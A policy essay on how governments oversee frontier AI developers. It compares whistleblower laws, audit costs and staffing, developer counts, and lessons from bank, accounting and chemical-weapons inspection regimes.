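California already requires the same anonymous channel as Illinois, including monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes the Illinois channel as an advance on California's law. Illinois does differ in its general Whistleblower Act, which the Illinois General Assembly amended to ban retaliation against an employee for disclosing, in good faith, any violation of the AI safety law. The amendment doesn't limit whom the employee may tell, so, read literally, it protects her if she tells an auditor or a journalist. However, many of the relevant employees work in California and may not be able to rely on it.

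The legislators also seem to have made a drafting mistake. They exempted employees' reports "made under Section 30" from public-records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20, and Section 30 has nothing to do with reports. A court might well read the exemption as they intended, but an engineer would prefer not to rely on that when deciding whether to give the attorney general her name.

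New York's AI safety law has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. An earlier version of the bill had them, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation for each employee, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. New York staff can still rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which JD Supra calls one of the broadest in the country. It covers independent contractors, so a freelance tester may have better protection in New York than in California, which has AI-specific rules.

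The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional link to a developer report anonymously. AIWI understands this to include contractors and suppliers. Officials can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning who the person is, which addresses a common weakness of anonymous tips. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within 14 whether the case is within its remit, and reports on follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

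Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. It covers relatives who could suffer retaliation at work, which would matter in San Francisco, where couples often both work in AI. It can also protect someone who goes public after the authorities fail to act in time, so officials have a reason to meet their deadlines. But it is doubtful that the directive would help an engineer fired in California.

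| Place | Who has protection | Notable features |
|---|---|---|
| California | Employees; wider protection for covered employees | Strong position in court; anonymous internal channel; no contractors |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Employees; wider protection for covered employees | Anonymous internal channel; no limit on whom an employee may tell about a violation |
| New York | Employees and contractors, under general law | Nothing specific to AI |
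| European Union | People with a professional link to the developer | Anonymous official channel; deadlines for replies |
| Federal bill | People who build and test advanced AI | Reinstatement and double back pay |

Connecticut has copied California's protections, as Wilson Sonsini note, and its ban on retaliation took effect in October 2026.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who warn Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, according to LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups support the bill and argues that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage people from coming forward. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, with no recorded action since its introduction.

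### Talking to the assessor

California's AI whistleblower law lists the people an employee may safely tell: the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, and a colleague with authority to investigate. Outside assessors are not on the list, so an OpenAI engineer who tells one of Apollo Research's embedded staff that her team skipped a check probably can't rely on the law if OpenAI fires her.

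OpenAI's own rules support the same conclusion, since an engineer outside its approved list can't raise a concern with Apollo in confidence. She could legally go to the attorney general instead, but that is a much more serious step, and many people who would answer a question over lunch won't take it. In Boise State Public Radio's report, Sydney Von Arx says employees matter to assessors because they "help you find your blind spots."

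The gap also weakens scheduled audits. The special whistleblower section in Illinois doesn't cover disclosures to the auditor whom the same law requires, so an employee who speaks frankly to one has to rely for protection on an open-ended provision in the general Whistleblower Act. Legislators in either state could fix this at almost no cost by adding auditors and assessors to the list of people to whom disclosures are protected. Employees would probably then be more honest in audits.

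### What scheduled reviews cost instead

A complaint system costs a developer very little in a year with few complaints. But even a thorough yearly audit would be a small expense for a company with $500 million in revenue. At the $1 million that Brundage and colleagues suggest, it would cost 0.2% of that revenue.

The federal audit proposal would reach companies with far less revenue. For a developer that only just met its thresholds over three years, three $1 million audits would cost about 6% of its $50 million in revenue, but would add only 0.3% to the $1 billion it spent on AI. Investors would barely notice the fee, but a small safety team's time is harder to replace, because the few people who can answer the auditor's questions also run the tests. If legislators extend audits to all frontier developers, this will be a good reason to make them shorter for smaller developers.

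The public also pays part of the cost, because someone in the attorney general's office has to read the audit reports and decide whether to sue. Illinois will pass its costs on to large developers, but the legislature did not say how to divide them. Under an equal split, a company that had just crossed the threshold would pay as much as Google. Complaints cost the public money too, since a regulator needs experts on hand to deal with a serious one, even if it comes only once every two years.

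Scheduled audits may also lead people to stop looking for problems. An engineer who knows that an auditor is coming in the spring might reasonably leave the problem to the auditor. In the example, anonymity and a duty to check made reporting worth $16,000 to her, against a cost of $12,000. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the audit will find the breach anyway, her report is worth half as much, $8,000, and she keeps quiet.

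Audits could leave the public worse off if they discourage insiders from reporting breaches. Suppose insiders report 40% of breaches when there are no audits, and an audit finds 30%. If every insider stays silent because of the audit, the share that comes to light falls from 40% to 30%.

Psychologists have found a similar effect in emergencies. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four other people were listening. Engineers who have months to think about a skipped test are in a very different position. An auditor who asks direct questions may also get information from people who would never have filed a complaint. Nobody has measured which effect is larger at an AI company.

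Auditors could reduce the risk by stating what they did not examine. Illinois requires them to describe the information they reviewed, but not to list what they left out. An engineer who read that nobody had checked the test servers would know that her report was still needed.

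## What changes when there are only a few developers

Most regulators need people like that engineer to tell them where to look, because they oversee far more companies than they can visit. The laws on frontier AI cover so few developers that a regulator could review each one every year, which removes one of the main reasons for waiting for complaints. Having so few developers also makes complaints riskier to file and gives each developer more leverage against the regulator.

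### How many developers the laws cover

There is no official count of large frontier developers yet. New York requires them to register by 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, so the state's list may provide the first one.

Brookings, a Washington think tank, estimates that California's law covers roughly five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. This estimate is uncertain because Brookings also writes that no current model exceeds the law's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, which would mean the law covers hardly anyone. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computing went into well-known models, had found two models above the threshold by mid-2025. It puts xAI's Grok-3 fairly confidently at 4.6 × 10²⁶ and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, much more speculatively, at 1.5 × 10²⁶.

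The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at a tenth of that threshold, 10²⁵ operations. The experts who chaired drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would have the systemic-risk duties, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10²⁵ from 12 developers, which fits that assumption. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33.

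Many more companies have the lighter duties that come with any general-purpose model. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Examining that many companies in depth would be much harder for a regulator than sending the requests, which it can do in a day.

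### What the forecasts predict

Forecasters have counted models rather than developers. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, base their forecast on the total computing power available for AI, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year. They assume that 40% of it, or 30% from 2027, goes into training models for release, and they divide that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. Their method reproduces the counts for 2020 to 2023 reasonably well, but this is a weak test because they fitted it to data from those years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses the same database as theirs and gets a similar figure for the start of 2027.

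| Date | Kumar and Manning: models above 10²⁶ (90% range) | Epoch AI: models above 10²⁶ (low and high scenarios) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | 24 (12–38) | About 30 (10–80) |
| Start of 2028 | 47 (27–81) | – |
| Start of 2029 | 81 (45–148) | – |
| Start of 2030 | – | 235 (61–528) |

The developers on Epoch AI's list averaged 2.75 models each. At that ratio, 24 models would mean about nine developers, 81 about 30, and 235 about 85. These developer estimates are probably too high, because the model counts are cumulative and many new models come from companies already on the list. The states' revenue threshold of $500 million would also exclude some developers.

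The forecasts may also be too high. In July 2026, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* still put the number of models above 10²⁶ at only "a handful". Another possible explanation for the low count is that developers have stopped publishing enough detail for outsiders to count their models. Either way, a legislator planning for the next two years should probably expect between five and 15 large developers, and shouldn't assume that the number will stay in that range.

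### The staffing arithmetic

Suppose a workplace safety agency can make 200 inspections a year among 20,000 firms. If it picks firms at random, it will inspect each one about once a century on average. If 1,000 of the firms are breaking the law, it will find about ten of them a year. If it instead uses its inspections to follow up 200 complaints, and half of those are right, it will find 100.

A regulator with the same capacity but only six developers to oversee could inspect each of them 33 times a year, so it wouldn't need complaints to decide which developers to inspect. It might still need them to decide which of the hundred commitments in a developer's framework to check, or which of the thousands of tests that a developer's staff run.

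Resident examiners are also feasible when there are only a few developers. A team of six at each of six developers, like METR's team at Anthropic, would take 36 people. The European unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the whole AI Office has 145 staff, with 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. They have other work, so the office couldn't simply station them at the developers, but the Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement. She wants them to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident.

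A regulator with *B* to spend each year can review *B*/*c* developers if each one costs *c*. New York, for example, has budgeted $10.4 million for its AI safety law, to pay for computer systems as well as staff, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. Assume that a resident examiner costs $300,000 a year, including office and equipment. Assume also that a thorough audit costs $1 million and a light one $450,000, in line with the estimates by Brundage and colleagues.

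| Kind of review | Yearly cost per developer | Developers covered with half of New York's budget | With all of it | With $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six resident examiners | $1.8 million | 2 | 5 | 27 |
| Thorough audit every year | $1 million | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Light audit every year | $450,000 | 11 | 23 | 111 |
| Thorough audit every three years | $333,000 | 15 | 31 | 150 |

Resident teams at six developers would cost $10.8 million, slightly more than New York's entire budget. Thorough yearly audits of all six would leave $4.4 million of that budget, but it could not cover eleven developers even if the state spent it on nothing else. Light audits would cost less, but they are too superficial to check compliance properly.

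These limits apply when the state pays. If each developer pays for its own review, funding grows with the number of developers, and a resident team would cost a company with $500 million in revenue about 0.36% of its revenue. The regulator would then run out of examiners before it ran out of money. Thirty developers would need 180 resident examiners and 85 would need 510, all of them able to understand a frontier lab and willing to work for less than such a lab would pay them.

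### Where other regulators draw the line

After the Enron scandal, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which set how often inspectors review the firms that audit listed companies. They inspect a firm every year if it regularly audits more than 100 of these companies, and a smaller firm at least once every three years. Only a dozen or so firms are above that threshold, but they audit most of the American stock market by value. Inspectors check only some of a firm's audits, choosing some because they look risky and others at random.

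How often a bank is examined depends on both its size and its record. Federal law normally requires a full examination every 12 months, but allows 18 for a bank with less than $3 billion in assets if it is well capitalised, well managed and not facing enforcement proceedings. A larger bank can't qualify for the longer interval, however good its record.

US regulators regularly examine all of the country's more than 4,000 banks, so universal review is possible even in an industry with many companies. Its feasibility depends at least as much on how much damage one company can do and who pays for the examiners as on the number of companies. But because there are only a few AI developers, reviewing all of them is cheap enough that a legislature could choose to do it without first building a large agency.

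### Why complaints get harder

A complaint about one of 20,000 firms can stay anonymous even if an official describes it in public. With six developers, a statement that "a developer delayed a biological-weapons test in March" might be enough for the company to recognise itself. Perhaps only a dozen of its employees knew about the delay, so the company might be able to work out who complained.

In the earlier example, an engineer was willing to report a breach if the regulator had a duty to check and anonymity cut her risk of retaliation to 1%. If the company instead narrows the suspects to 12 and picks one to blame, her risk is about 8%. Her expected cost rises from $12,000 to about $85,000, which exceeds the expected benefit of $16,000, so she stays silent. If she loses her job, she can apply to only five other large developers, where people may well know her former boss.

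Official summaries are also hard to anonymize when there are only a few developers. The Illinois General Assembly requires the state's emergency management agency to give legislators "anonymized and aggregated" information about critical safety incidents each year from 2029. If only one incident occurs in a year, officials have nothing to aggregate it with. They would have to choose between a summary that identifies the developer and one too vague to be useful.

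Regular reviews can help conceal a tip. When a regulator opens reviews only after complaints, a company under review knows that somebody complained. But if every developer has a review each spring, the reviewer can ask for the delayed test along with 50 other documents, and the company can't tell whether a tip prompted the request. This works only if the reviewer asks the other developers similar questions. The Illinois act has no procedure for passing a tip to the auditor, which seems like an oversight worth fixing.

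Rivals probably know more about a developer than any other outsider. They hire each other's staff, run similar tests, and know roughly how long a proper test takes. They also gain more from complaining when there are few of them. If a successful complaint costs a developer $100 million in sales and its competitors share those sales equally, each of five competitors gets $20 million. Each of 19,999 competitors would get about $5,000, which wouldn't cover the legal fees. So rivals in a small industry have a stronger incentive to report real breaches, but also to make false complaints.

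But six companies that compete in the same market every day can easily retaliate against each other. A developer that files a complaint in June may face one by September, and nearly every developer has some promise that it kept late or incompletely. They may all be safest if nobody complains, and they could settle into that arrangement without discussing it. It is hard to predict whether the temptation to complain or the fear of retaliation will be stronger.

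A regulator with only a few developers to oversee also has too few cases for statistics. Suppose a state changes its audit rules and the share of audits that find a serious breach falls from 30% to 20%. By the usual statistical standards, the state would need about 290 audits under each set of rules to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. With six developers audited once a year, that would take about 97 years. Even if all six passed every audit for five years, the 30 clean reports would still be compatible with a true rate of serious breaches of nearly 10% a year at each company.

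Having so few developers rules out the method that worked well in workplace safety, where researchers used past data to predict which sites were dangerous. A regulator of six developers has to learn the way air accident investigators do, by studying each failure closely. Each framework contains many commitments, so the reviewer could still collect useful figures on small lapses, though 20 lapses at one company may all have the same cause.

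### A test from chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines routine inspections with a strong right of petition. Any of its 193 member states that suspects another of a breach can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site on the other's territory. The accused state cannot refuse, although it may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of the treaty organisation's executive council vote against it within 12 hours.

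As far as the public record shows, no state has ever demanded a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors from the treaty's organisation make around 200 routine visits to chemical plants in a normal year.

Members do not always trust each other. In 2024, for example, the United States accused Russia of using the choking agent chloropicrin against Ukrainian troops. But a state that demands an inspection has to reveal some of what it knows, will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing, and may receive a demand in return. Rival AI developers would have much the same worries.

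There are other possible explanations for why no member has requested a challenge inspection. The threat of one may deter breaches, in which case the right works without being used. Members also have less drastic options, such as asking for clarification or for technical help, as Britain did after the Salisbury poisonings in 2018. The comparison is also limited, because 193 states with armies and embassies are not much like six companies. The record still suggests that a right to demand a review can go unused for decades when only potential targets hold it. A legislature that wanted petitions about AI developers would do better to give the right to campaign groups and researchers as well as to rivals.

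Routine inspections are not enough, though, because they cover only the sites that states have declared, and a government with a secret weapons plant won't declare it. An auditor who starts from a developer's own list of models and tests could likewise miss a model or test that the developer hasn't disclosed.

The International Atomic Energy Agency can call for a special inspection itself, without waiting for a rival state to make an accusation. In 1993 it asked to see two undeclared sites in North Korea after its earlier inspections had found discrepancies in the country's account of its plutonium. North Korea refused, so the power has its limits. An AI regulator that reviewed every developer each year could likewise use what it learned to order an extra review, if the law let it.

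### A small agency and a few rich companies

The case for reviewing every developer assumes that the regulator has enough resources to deal with companies that resist. New York's new office made its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. More staff are coming, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November. Even so, the smallest company that qualifies as a large developer has revenue about 48 times the law's entire budget. It could dispute every request for documents, and the legal bills would be small relative to its revenue.

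The risk that examiners come to side with the company they review is greater in a small industry, even if they never work on its premises. An examiner of six AI developers knows which companies are likely to employ her later, which gives her a reason to please them that an inspector of 20,000 restaurants doesn't have.

Charging developers fees can also make the state depend on them. If six developers pay equal shares of Illinois's administrative charge and one refuses, a sixth of the income is missing. The legislature partly anticipated this, as the state can add a past deficit to later bills and penalise non-payment by an amount equal to the fees owed. The penalty for not filing a disclosure statement is weaker. It is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is about 0.07% of the revenue of the smallest developer that counts as large.

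The problem is worse for private auditors. Under international ethics rules for accountants, a firm's independence is threatened when one listed client supplies more than 15% of its fees for two years running. If the market consisted of six developers of equal size, a specialist AI auditor that worked for all of them would still exceed that threshold, because each would supply 16.7% of its fees. An auditor with three such clients would lose a third of its income by offending one of them. Large accounting firms could easily stay under 15%, but they often want to sell developers other services.

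Brundage and colleagues suggest that standard terms of engagement would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor, and that several specialist organisations could carry out an audit together. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation from those who do poor work. Withdrawing accreditation would help most if other auditors could take over. If only two firms can do the job and one loses its accreditation, the other has every developer as a client, so the regulator may hesitate.

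### When a review becomes a diplomatic incident

All five companies that Brookings names are American, so a European Commission investigation of any of them may offend the US government. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". If there were thousands of regulated firms from dozens of countries, a single case would rarely come to a president's attention.

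This seems to be a reason for scheduled reviews. If the Commission opens a case because of a complaint, it has to explain why it chose that company and why now. It could answer more easily if it reviewed every provider, including European and Chinese ones, in the same year. But a fixed schedule wouldn't protect the Commission from a government that objected to the reviews altogether, and it could make things worse by annoying all the developers at once. They could then lobby together, whereas when a single company is investigated, its competitors usually welcome it.

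### The developers nobody reviews

Reviewing every large developer still leaves out start-ups whose revenue is below the states' threshold. A developer may also train a dangerously capable model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, since researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation.

A regulator that spent all its time with six famous companies might be the last to hear about such a developer. Complaints are more useful here because there are too many small developers to visit. When New York's law takes effect in January 2027, members of the public will be able to report suspected critical safety incidents at any frontier developer, whatever its revenue. But they won't be able to use that channel for concerns about a model below the compute threshold, because an incident has to involve a frontier model. A regulator could at least accept reports about smaller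 models and pass them to whoever is responsible for the law that does apply.

### Public or private auditors?

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) argue that governments should do more of the auditing themselves when there are few developers and the risks are uncertain. They compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, mainly in the United States, and asked who designs each audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. Public bodies did more where an accident could hurt many outsiders, the risks were poorly understood, compliance was expensive to verify and the information was sensitive. They also did more where a few companies dominated the market.

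In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved at every step. For the security of radio devices, private firms collect and judge the evidence, and the government only judges those firms. Frontier AI looks much more like aviation on most of these measures.

The comparison describes what governments do, and Stein and colleagues say they did not measure how well it works. Governments might have taken over auditing in concentrated industries for historical reasons, or because a few large companies found it easier to deal with officials, and nine cases are too few to tell.

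They want public bodies to run the evaluations that need access to a model's internal workings, but think that private firms under public oversight may be more efficient at auditing governance and security. Much of a compliance review concerns governance, so this isn't an argument against the Illinois system of private auditors. It does suggest that a state official should be involved when a review checks whether a promised safeguard works on the model.

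The small number of developers makes the case for public auditors stronger than that, I-beams of bureaucracy notwithstanding.

An agency is a lot to set up for six reviews a year, but officials could do that many themselves, and private auditors are most useful when there are too many audits for officials to do. A private auditor could also lose a third of its income by offending one developer, a risk that a public auditor doesn't face.

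The difficulty is finding people to do the reviews. Stein and colleagues think that a jurisdiction the size of the US or the EU might need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI, though they call this a rough first estimate and it covers much more than compliance. The Paypers reports that a new centre at Binghamton University in New York, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help the state's office review developers' frameworks. A university may find it easier than a government department to hire researchers, but it should name its donors publicly.

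### If the number grows

According to Kumar and Manning, governments can cope with more models either by expanding their capacity and asking less of developers whose models are less risky, or by narrowing the rules to cover fewer models.

A law could narrow its coverage by tying the threshold to the frontier. If it covered every new model trained with at least a tenth of the computing used for the largest model so far, Kumar and Manning expect that it would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028, with no upward trend. The regulator's workload would stay roughly constant. The drawback is that a model dangerous enough to regulate in 2026 would drop out of the rules by 2028 because bigger ones had appeared, although it would be no safer.

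The other way is to copy the audit-firm inspectors and review the largest developers more often. Suppose there are 30 developers, and the ten largest get a thorough audit every year while the other 20 get one every three years on average. That makes about 17 audits a year, costing $17 million. If the regulator picks the smaller developers at random, those it has just audited can't count on a long gap before the next audit.

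With 85 developers, the same rule would produce 35 audits a year. A regulator that could manage only 20 would have to leave some out, and would again need complaints to help it choose. However, if it reviewed every developer each year, it would collect 290 audits in under three and a half years, and even at 20 a year it would start to learn which kinds of developer break their promises. Anonymous complaints would also be safer to make. In nearly every respect, the case for complaints gets stronger as the industry grows.

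The number of developers could also shrink. In Epoch AI's low scenario, only one or two keep investing enough to build the largest models. Resident teams at two developers would cost just $3.6 million a year, but the regulator would have almost no one to compare each company with, and either company could cause a political crisis by threatening to leave.

Legislators would do well to write these changes into the law in advance, for instance by stating that yearly audits apply to the ten largest developers, regardless of how many developers there are in total. Waiting has already caused trouble in Europe. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold, which dates from 2023. Experts and national governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed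 to doing so.
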